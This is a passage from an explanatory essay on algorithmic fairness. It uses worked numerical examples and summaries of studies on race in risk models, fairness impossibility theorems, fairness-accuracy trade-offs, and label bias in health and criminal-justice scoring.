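The exact match between prediction and outcome in the version with race is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a model with a separate term for each group tends to reproduce each group's average in the data used to fit it, whether or not it would do so for new patients. The version with race also finds more cancers partly by flagging more people. It rates 58.5% of all Black women as intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% without race, although even women in the high-risk category have an average six-year risk below 1%. Kerlikowske and colleagues acknowledge that more screening brings false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. The case for including race therefore depends on the weight given to those harms relative to the harm of finding a cancer late.

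Other medical models lose little or no accuracy when race is left out. In 2007, researchers published a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Its estimates were 15 to 18% lower for Black and Hispanic women than for white women. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that a 2021 version, which replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic high blood pressure, performed as well as the original. Lung function equations without race also predicted respiratory disease and death about as accurately as equations that include it.

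The lending example shows why the results vary. When the lender deletes country of birth, an immigrant with a long credit history scores 0.16 too low. This error is the effect of being an immigrant (0.2) multiplied by the share of people with the same history who are not immigrants (0.8). It disappears if the attribute has no effect once the model includes the other features, which seems to be nearly true of the caesarean calculator. It also disappears if the attribute can be predicted perfectly from the other features. In that case, deleting the column doesn't reduce accuracy, but only because the model can still use the same information through proxies.

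Even a heart disease model can fall between these cases. In the study of people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a serious cardiovascular event within three years. The researchers estimated that dropping race would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about three percentage points, so the other features must account for most of the 15-point gap. PREVENT offers a postcode deprivation index as an optional substitute for race, but a patient may be much richer or poorer than their neighbours.

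Adding race to a model can also make it miss more cases in some groups. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared two models for emergency patients, one with race as an input and one without. When race was included, the share of patients the model correctly identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% among admitted Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among admitted Hispanic patients. Both models had an overall accuracy of 76.75%.

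The reported error rates imply that the hospital admitted about 28% of Black patients and 44% of white patients. A model with access to race can learn this difference and lower Black patients' scores, so fewer of them cross the cutoff. The model with access to race also raised fewer false alarms about Black patients. Whether the lower scores are better depends on whether doctors were admitting the right people, which we can't tell from the label.

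### The admissions study

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that such results do not justify withholding race. In their view, a preference for fairness should change only how one uses a prediction, not how one makes it. A college that wants to admit more Black students should therefore estimate every applicant's prospects as accurately as possible, with race included, and then lower its threshold for Black applicants if necessary. In their empirical college admissions example, including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

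An invented example shows how both can improve at once. A college has 120 places and wants students who will earn good grades. Many white applicants have had coaching that raises their test scores, so the same score predicts higher grades for a Black applicant than for a white one.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of good grades | Admitted without race | Admitted with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, high score | 100 | 70% | 100 | 80 |
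| White, middling score | 100 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black, high score | 20 | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| Black, middling score | 20 | 75% | 0 | 20 |
| Expected number with good grades | | | 86 | 87 |

A model that doesn't use race can rank applicants only by their test scores, so the college admits everyone with a high score. If the model uses race, it also identifies the 20 Black applicants whose middling scores understate their ability. The college then admits twice as many Black students and expects slightly better grades overall.

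The gain depends on the direction of the difference. If Black students earned worse grades than white students with the same test scores, perhaps because of hostility on campus, adding race to the model would lower their predictions. The college would then have to lower the threshold for Black students to admit as many of them as before. Kleinberg and colleagues' advice is sound for a college that wants to do this and is allowed to. But a lender that cares only about profit would use the extra information to refuse the 80 immigrants with short credit histories. Withholding an attribute is a crude way to restrain such a decision-maker, and averaging would be more precise. The Supreme Court's ruling on admissions also limits how far an American college can follow the advice.

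More recent work on admissions is divided. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) examined how much an applicant's rank changed when researchers retrained a ranking model on different random samples of the same data. Under every policy they tried, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, and removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) found that leaving out race and ethnicity introduced no notable bias into predictions of first-year grades and might make them fairer. Sanchez works for ACT, which sells the admissions test that the best-performing models relied on.

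### Coins without labels

In these examples, a decision-maker could often improve the scores by collecting better information, such as a payslip instead of country of birth or a blood pressure reading instead of race. Hedden asks what fairness requires when no such information exists.

A footnote in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* contains a version of the paper's coin example in which the coins are unlabeled. Everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of landing heads, and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The predictor knows this but can't learn anything else about a person's coin. If the rooms are equally full and the predictor ignores them, the best score for everyone is 0.2, and averaging over the rooms gives the same score. That score is calibrated for the two rooms together, but it is twice the true chance in room A and two thirds of it in room B.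 The only scores calibrated within each room are 0.1 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B, which depend only on the room.

So a model can't always be both blind to groups and calibrated within them. Hedden allows that this may be a real dilemma in which any choice is unfair in some respect. If it isn't, he would rather give up blindness than calibration.

His preference is easy to share when the groups are rooms, because the people in room B have no history of being mistreated. It is harder to share if the rooms stand for races and the scores set insurance premiums. Suppose heads means a claim of 1,000 euros. Calibrated premiums would be 100 euros in room A and 300 in room B, while an insurer that ignored the room would charge everyone 200. People in room A could complain that they pay twice their expected claims, and people in room B could answer that they did not choose their coins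 and that the others should share the burden. EU law requires such sharing between men and women, so insurers must charge both the same price even if they can predict each sex's claims perfectly.

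## Do accuracy and fairness trade off?

When EU insurers charge men and women the same price, they knowingly use a less accurate prediction of each customer's claims. Many people think that designers generally give up some accuracy to gain some fairness. People often confuse two arguments for this view. One is that measures of fairness conflict with each other, and the other is that adding a requirement to the best available rule can only make the result worse.

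### Fairness measures that conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the COMPAS dispute with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p, so pN people have the outcome. If the false negative rate is FNR, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. For each correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

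FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
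| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The tool could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 0.20 and keep its PPV at 0.6, but only by missing 70% of the people in that group who have the outcome instead of 30%.

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. With those base rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants even if PPV and FNR had been the same for both. The actual ratio was close to 2, mainly because the tool missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants.

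Chouldechova also worked out how a difference in false positive rates can affect prison sentences. Suppose a court gives three years to everyone with a high-risk label and one year to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of Black and white defendants would then differ by two years times the difference in their false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, the Black defendants' sentences would be about five months longer on average.

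Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If x is less than 1, this gives

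p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups, then either p is also the same, or x is 1, which forces y to be 0 and means the model identifies everyone correctly. Even if the conditions are met only approximately, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the prediction must be nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a human judge who estimates probabilities faces the same conflict.

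Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but the most accurate scores may still fail them, as in Hedden's coin example. Scoring everyone at 0.5 there would meet the conditions but raise the number of wrong predictions from 12 to 20 out of 40.

The identity and the theorem describe a conflict between measures of fairness, so they do not by themselves show that a designer must give up accuracy to be fair. Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. If PPV rose to 0.9 and FNR fell to 0.1 in the two groups of 1,000, the false positive rates would be about 0.10 and 0.04. The gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to 6, although the first rate would still be 2.3 times the second.

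### What a constraint costs

The other argument, from optimisation, is that a fairness requirement removes some of the rules we can choose from, so the best remaining rule can't be more accurate than the best original one. Accuracy stays the same if the best original rule already meets the requirement, and usually falls if it doesn't.

In the redlining example, the bank's 100 white applicants include 72 good risks, and its 100 Black applicants include 48. A loan to a good risk earns the bank 2,100 euros on average, and a loan to a poor risk loses 2,400. The bank therefore does best by lending to all 120 good risks and no one else, for an expected profit of 252,000 euros.

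Suppose a regulator requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. If the bank lends to 48 people in each group, it expects a profit of 201,600 euros. If it lends to 72 in each, it must include 24 poor risks, and its expected profit falls to 194,400 euros. A bank that cares about profit will therefore choose 48. The requirement lowers its profit by a fifth, and 24 creditworthy white applicants lose their loans while no Black applicant gains one.

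*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to pretrial detention. It assumes that detaining a person has a fixed cost, c, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detention is then worthwhile if the person's probability of committing a violent crime is at least c, so the best rule uses one threshold for everyone. The paper proves that if detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across races, the best rule uses a different threshold for each race.

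To estimate the trade-off, "Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" trained its own risk model on records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, without race as an input. Each decision rule it compared detained 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
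| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also detained Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants, 40% compared with 18%. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the county scored these people in 2013 and 2014. They also count only immediate effects, so they leave out any crime that detention causes later. The theoretical point has held up better. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that it doesn't depend on different base rates, because a single threshold will lead to more detentions in a group with more people at the high end of the risk scale, even if both groups have the same average risk.

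### One correction on many datasets

More recent estimates of the trade-off vary widely. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the same correction in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, lending, health and education. The correction leaves a trained model unchanged but gives each group its own cutoffs, chosen here to equalize the groups' rates of positive predictions.

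In one evaluation, the models predicted which of 18,692 law students would pass the bar exam. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees.

| Model | Racial gap in predicted pass rates, before | After | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
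| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 0.159 |

The gap nearly disappeared in all three models, but gradient boosting lost 16 times as much accuracy as the random forest. Narla takes this as a counterexample to the idea that a large gain in fairness must come with a large loss of accuracy.

The correction also changed what the models optimised, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The original models used a standard cutoff, while the corrected ones maximised balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among students who pass and the share among those who fail. Suppose 90 of 100 students pass. Predicting that everyone will pass is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. A rule that is right for about 80% of each group has a balanced accuracy of about 80%, but its ordinary accuracy is also about 80%, 10 points below the first rule's. Some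 of the 0.159 difference may therefore have nothing to do with fairness. Narla acknowledges this and says that separating the two effects would take a run with the new objective but no fairness constraint.

The random forest's small loss of accuracy is also uncertain. Narla chose the cutoffs using the records that had trained the models. A random forest can fit its training records almost perfectly, so cutoffs that suit them may not suit new people. In the health data and one of the education datasets, the random forest's gap grew after the correction, but it shrank when Narla chose the cutoffs on separate records.

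Elsewhere, the loss of accuracy was 0.035 or less for COMPAS and for predictions of income, and between 0.071 and 0.133 for the health data. In three of the four cases where the gap was already below 0.05, the correction widened it, moving these models further from parity.

### The best attainable combinations

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) study which trade-offs remain after a designer has removed every avoidable error. They describe each possible algorithm by its error rates for two groups, Red and Blue. One algorithm beats another if it has lower error rates for both groups and a smaller gap between those rates. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the pairs of error rates that no algorithm beats.

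The shape of the trade-off depends on whether the model's inputs are "group-balanced", which means that the best algorithm for each group has a lower error rate for that group than for the other. Suppose the best algorithm for Red has error rates of 10% for Red and 20% for Blue, while the best one for Blue has error rates of 25% for Red and 12% for Blue. If a designer chose between them at random for each person, using the first about 57% of the time, both groups would have error rates of about 16.5%. Equal error rates are possible here without making both groups worse off, so nobody can use fairness to justify a policy that raises errors for both.

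The inputs can also be "group-skewed", meaning that one group has fewer errors under both the algorithm that is best for it and the one that is best for the other group. Liang and colleagues say this may happen when a hospital records rich patients' medical data more accurately than poor patients'. If even the best algorithm for poor patients makes fewer errors about rich ones, the hospital can close the gap only by making more errors about rich patients, and sometimes only by making more errors about both groups. Someone who cares enough about equality might still choose to do this.

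If the algorithm can use group membership, the designer can set each group's error rate separately. Every point on the frontier then gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error rate, and the designer can narrow the gap between the groups' error rates further only by adding errors for the other group. Philosophers call this levelling down. Equalizing lending rates at the bank had a similar result, as 24 white applicants lost their loans and no Black applicant gained one.

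Liang and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how the features relate to the outcome in each group. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) ask what happens when the designer has to learn this from limited data. Their designer fits a single linear model for both groups, using a sample from each and weighting Red's errors by λ and Blue's by 1 − λ.

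A model fitted this way generally falls short of the frontier, and the shortfall can affect one group much more than the other. In one simulation, the designer had data on 15 features for each of 30 people per group, and Blue's features varied 2.5 times as much as Red's. Although the designer gave both groups equal weight, learning from so few people raised the prediction error more for Blue than for Red.

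Fallah and colleagues also derived how to divide a data-collection budget. If the designer already knows how the features are distributed, and outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, Red's share of the new records should be

λρ_R / (λρ_R + (1 − λ)ρ_B),

where ρ measures how much a group's features vary. With equal weights and the spreads from that simulation, 71% of the new records should come from Blue. If the designer must also learn how the features are distributed, the best division moves closer to half and half as the groups become more different.

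Fallah and colleagues' guarantee for the whole frontier improves roughly with the square root of the sample sizes, so halving the possible shortfall takes about four times as much data. They tested these results only in simulations, which don't measure how far the models that banks and courts use fall short. But the results show why a real model is unlikely to be on the frontier, and a model off the frontier can become fairer without becoming less accurate.

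### Where the extra errors come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offered a way to find such improvements. They split each group's average error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features.
- Bias is the error that arises because this type of model, on average, misses the best prediction. In this sense, the word has nothing to do with prejudice.
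- Variance is the error that arises because the model depends on which people happened to be in the training data.

For the squared error of a score, the parts simply add up. If π(x) is the true rate of the outcome among people with record x,

expected squared error = π(x)(1 − π(x)) + (average score − π(x))² + variance of the score,

where the average and the variance are taken over different training samples.

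In the renters and owners example, 75% of renters and 80% of owners repay. Suppose the lender estimates these rates from 20 past renters and 200 past owners, and its formula also subtracts 0.10 from every renter's score.

| Part of the squared error | Renters | Owners | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1875 | 0.1600 | More informative features |
| Bias | 0.0100 | 0 | A better or more flexible formula |
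| Variance | 0.0094 | 0.0008 | More past borrowers |
| Total | 0.2069 | 0.1608 | |

The gap between renters and owners is 0.046. Correcting the formula and collecting records of 180 more renters would reduce it to about 0.028. Payslips that separated good renters and owners from weak ones would lower the noise to 0.165 for renters and 0.150 for owners, reducing the gap to about 0.015. None of these steps makes the scores less accurate for either group.

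Bias and variance are kinds of estimation error, as described earlier, while coarsening error is part of the noise. If people's outcomes are partly a matter of chance, the rest of the noise is that chance, which more data about them could not remove.

Chen and colleagues proved that if two groups have different amounts of noise, a model can have equal errors for both only if it gets more information or makes worse predictions than it could. But they argue that making worse predictions is justified only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can record further useful features.

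In their experiments, they used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Extending the trend, they estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates.

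Comparing error rates within smaller groups can suggest which features to add. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managers into finer categories. In predictions of death among 25,879 intensive care patients, error rates for people with cancer ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests that a hospital should start by collecting better data on cancer.

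### Short lists and property taxes

Sometimes even a fairness constraint reduces accuracy very little. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can't help everyone who needs it. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail, the city of San Jose had more apartment buildings than it could inspect, and El Salvador wanted to support 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The study also included a fourth case, help for 1,000 school fundraising appeals, because its data were public.

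Rodolfa and colleagues argue that fairness in such programmes means reaching the same share of those in need in each group. The original models did not do this. In Kansas, for example, they reached a 40% to 100% higher share of white people in need than of Black people in need. Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate cutoff for each group, which made the shares equal while keeping the list the same length. They chose the cutoffs using older records and tested them on later ones.

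The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and in none of the four cases did it change precision, the share of listed people who turned out to need help, by more than one percentage point. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of precision. With few time periods to compare, their tests could miss a small loss, but a loss that small would rarely matter to a programme.

The loss of accuracy can be small because the adjustment mostly swaps people near the cutoff. If a county removes 40 white people with a 55% risk from a list of 500 and adds 40 Black people with a 50% risk, it can expect to reach two fewer people in need, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points.

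Rodolfa and colleagues expect fairness to reduce accuracy more when a programme can serve a larger share of people, or when the features predict need much less well for one group. The Broward County estimates fit the first expectation, since the rules there detained 30% of defendants, while El Salvador's programme would have reached about 3% of students. But the Broward County estimates measure a rise in violent crime and the El Salvador estimates measure a loss of precision, so the comparison is only suggestive.

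*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy and fairness improve together in American property taxes. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value. An assessor who knows little about each home tends to put its value too close to the average. If a house worth $100,000 is assessed at $150,000 and one worth $500,000 is assessed at $450,000, a 1% tax takes 1.5% of the first home's real value and 0.9% of the second's. Economists call such a tax regressive, and Smith and colleagues treat less regressive taxes as fairer.

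The study used 26 million sales from 2,844 counties. One experiment compared models that used only three features of each property with models that used more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. A more realistic test added public census data about the neighbourhood to the counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the remaining nine, one improved while the other worsened.

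Greater accuracy doesn't always make a property tax fairer. Owners can appeal if they think an assessment is too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. If appeals mainly correct the values of overvalued expensive homes, assessments become more accurate on average, but more of the tax shifts onto cheaper homes.

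Smith and colleagues compare their models with simple models and current assessments, and they accept that trade-offs may be more common for an assessor already performing close to the best possible level. Their measure of fairness also makes accuracy and fairness more likely to agree, because it compares each assessment with the home's sale price. A perfectly accurate assessment therefore produces a perfectly proportional tax. Such a tax follows Aristotle's geometric proportion, with the home's value as the merit and the tax as the share.

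### Where the two sides disagree

The researchers who find a trade-off and those who don't often start from different places. The redlining bank shows how both can be right.

| Policy | Expected profit (euros) | Loans to white applicants | Loans to Black applicants | Good risks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores based on postcode | 120,000 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 |
| Scores based on full records | 252,000 | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 0 |
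| Full records and equal lending rates | 201,600 | 48 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 24 |

If the bank replaces the postcode scores with scores based on full records, it makes more money, narrows the gap in lending rates from 60 points to 24, and stops refusing good risks. Someone who studied only this change would find no trade-off. The conflict appears when a bank that already uses full records has to equalise its lending rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues started from the best rule for their risk estimates, while Smith and colleagues started from assessments that almost everywhere put too much of the tax on cheaper homes. (Some apparent trade-offs have another source, because, as *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) shows, they can arise from measuring accuracy against biased records.)

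The two sides also mean different things by "fairness". For much of the machine learning literature, the bank becomes fairer when it equalises its lending rates. For Bothmann and colleagues, fairness means giving each person the treatment the rule prescribes for them. Unless a norm says that the difference in risk between the groups should not count, the bank becomes less fair by that standard, because it refuses 24 people whom its own rule would accept. The imaginary county that swaps 40 people on its list of 500 also becomes less fair in this sense, because each person it drops has a higher risk than the person who takes their place, even though the swap hardly affects precision.

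Parity between groups can improve even while predictions for most people get worse. In Narla's data from Lending Club, an American online lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio close to 1 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, although only 20% of all borrowers defaulted. The change to balanced accuracy may partly explain this high rate. The corrected model would seem fair to poor borrowers if judged only by the ratio, but it predicted default for far more of them than before.

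Better treatment of individuals can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose the lender in the example of renters and owners starts to check payslips, but only owners have them. It now refuses the 50 owners with a repayment probability of 0.7, as its rule requires, but still refuses all the renters, including the 50 it should accept. The number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 50, and no correct decision becomes wrong. But the remaining errors all affect renters, so the gap between the groups' error rates grows from zero to 50 percentage points. The gap in lending rates falls from 100 points to 50. Whether the payslips made lending fairer depends on which of these three measures matters.

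Under these definitions, the impossibility theorems still hold for group measures. When base rates differ, no model short of perfect prediction can satisfy all of those measures. A binding parity requirement also reduces accuracy for someone who already uses the most accurate rule. But making an existing model fairer doesn't have to make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues, Rodolfa and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues all give examples where accuracy doesn't fall, or falls too little to matter.

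Accuracy and correct treatment of individuals can still conflict. They coincide if every score is exactly right, but a change that improves accuracy on average can make some people's scores worse. In the example of Roth and colleagues' method, reconciling two models lowered the average error, but the safer half of a mixed group of borrowers lost their loans as a result. A lender that wants to treat individuals correctly therefore has to check both how much a change reduces the average error and whose scores it makes worse.

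## What must an accurate model be accurate about?

Measuring accuracy means comparing a model's scores with recorded outcomes, or labels. A label often differs from the outcome people care about. Courts want to know about crimes, for example, but the police record arrests. If the difference is systematic rather than random, the labels are biased. A model that never receives a protected attribute can then look accurate on every available measure while the people who rely on it treat some groups worse than others.

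### Health costs instead of illness

American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

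The software based its scores on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The scores were supposed to reflect health needs, but the software was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

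| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were close to calibrated within both groups as predictions of cost, but badly miscalibrated as predictions of illness. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

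Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other causes, such as the difficulty of reaching a clinic or leaving work, doctors' attitudes, and distrust of the health system. Even a perfect forecast of costs would, on average, have ranked Black patients below white patients who were just as ill.

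The researchers estimated the effect on the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's records, again without race. One predicted total costs and another how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each also predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, but the top 3% of patients was 14.1% Black under the cost model and 26.7% Black under the illness model. The illness model's top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's. Switching to the illness model therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with a fairly small loss of accuracy about costs.

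Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have been expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

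The hospital meant worthiness in the treatment rule to be the need for care, but the software estimated spending. Estimating spending made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. If that had been the only aim, the scores would have suited the rule, and Black patients' complaint would have been about the rule itself. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label for need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

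### Arrests instead of crimes

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by counting arrests. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, points out that arrests also depend on the chance of detection, political influence, trust in the police and knowledge of one's legal rights. Nobody has a complete record of crimes to check arrests against, whereas a hospital can check its labels against blood tests.

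*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding an informative feature can make risk scores worse when the labels are biased. Suppose 200 people each have one past arrest, and half of them live in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so people in that area commit fewer offences, on average, for each arrest. If past behaviour is a guide to the future, they are also less likely than the other 100 to offend again.

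| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend again | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that the police arrest an offender | 80% | 40% |
| Will be arrested again | 24% | 16% |
| Score without the area | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score with the area | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Adding the area makes the scores match arrests exactly, but it gives the higher scores to the people less likely to offend. The average squared difference between the scores and the true rates of offending rises from 0.025 to about 0.031.

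Let S be the score with the extra feature and Y the true outcome. Among people who are alike in all other recorded features, adding the feature changes the squared error by

Var(S) − 2Cov(S, Y).

Here that is 0.0016 + 0.0040 = 0.0056. Because the variance can't be negative, a feature that changes the scores makes them worse whenever the covariance is zero or negative. Analysts should leave out a feature that, among otherwise similar people, is associated with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime. This version of the rule assumes that the score is linear in the feature. If the labels contain only random errors unrelated to anyone's features, extra information generally still helps.

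This qualifies the earlier advice to reduce coarsening by recording more about each person. It is also hard to apply, because analysts can measure how a feature relates to arrests but not to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county, but they had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions. If neighbourhood strongly influences crime, it may belong in the model after all.

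### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

Label bias can also create an apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) describes two earlier results. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl (2020) found that a fairness constraint can raise accuracy on unbiased data. Michael Wick and colleagues (2019) simulated fair labels for their test data and found that accuracy and fairness rose together.

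Suppose an employer interviews 90 men and 90 women. Men and women with the same interview result are equally likely to suit the job, but past supervisors recorded a third of the suitable women as unsuitable.

| Interview result | Women | Suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Middling | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Low | 30 | 3 | 2 |

A model trained on these records recommends people whose recorded chance of being suitable is above 50%. It picks the men with high and middling results but only the women with high ones. If a rule of equal selection rates led the employer to accept the women with middling results as well, the number of correct decisions about women would fall from 64 to 58 according to the supervisors' records, but rise from 66 to 72 according to the women's actual suitability.

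The employer could also equalise the rates by rejecting the middling men, which would make six more decisions wrong. If the supervisors had been right about the women, accepting the middling women would have reduced actual accuracy as well as accuracy measured against the records. The employer can't tell from the records alone whether the supervisors were right, so using a constraint to correct labels requires outside evidence that the labels are biased.

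### A world without the attribute's effects

*What Is Fairness?* handles protected attributes by changing what the model should predict. Suppose two people differ only in ethnicity, and one is more likely to be rearrested as a result, perhaps because the police use racial profiling. Their true probabilities differ, so treating them differently isn't descriptively unfair. But if ethnicity is a protected attribute, the paper calls such treatment "normatively unfair", because society may decide to bear the consequences of ethnicity collectively instead of leaving them to the individual.

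Worthiness then becomes ψ(i), the person's probability of the outcome in a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. Fair treatment is s(ψ(i)) instead of s(π(i)). Deleting the attribute from the data would not remove its effects on income, address or criminal record.

Nobody has data from the FiND world, so analysts approximate it by "warping" real data. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) do this by rank in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*. They draw a graph of which variables affect which. For each feature that the protected attribute affects, they find a person's rank within their own group, after adjusting for unaffected variables such as age. They then replace the person's value with the one at the same rank in a reference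 group. They warp the recorded outcomes in a similar way, train an ordinary model on the altered data, and warp each new applicant's features before scoring them.

Suppose a native-born applicant's risk of default is 0.30 minus 0.02 for each year of credit history, and an immigrant with the same history has a risk 0.10 higher. Native-born applicants are the reference group.

| Rank within group | Immigrant's history | Native-born applicant's history | Immigrant's real risk | Immigrant's warped risk |
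|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 3 years | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 years | 5 years | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 years | 8 years | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 years | 10 years | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 6 years | 12 years | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Marta's bank refuses applicants whose risk is above one third, so it would refuse the third immigrant, whose real risk is 0.34. Removing only the direct effect of being an immigrant would lower his risk to 0.24. Warping also changes his credit history from three years to eight, which lowers his risk to 0.14, the same as the third native-born applicant's. The immigrants keep their order, so the one with the longest history still has the lowest risk.

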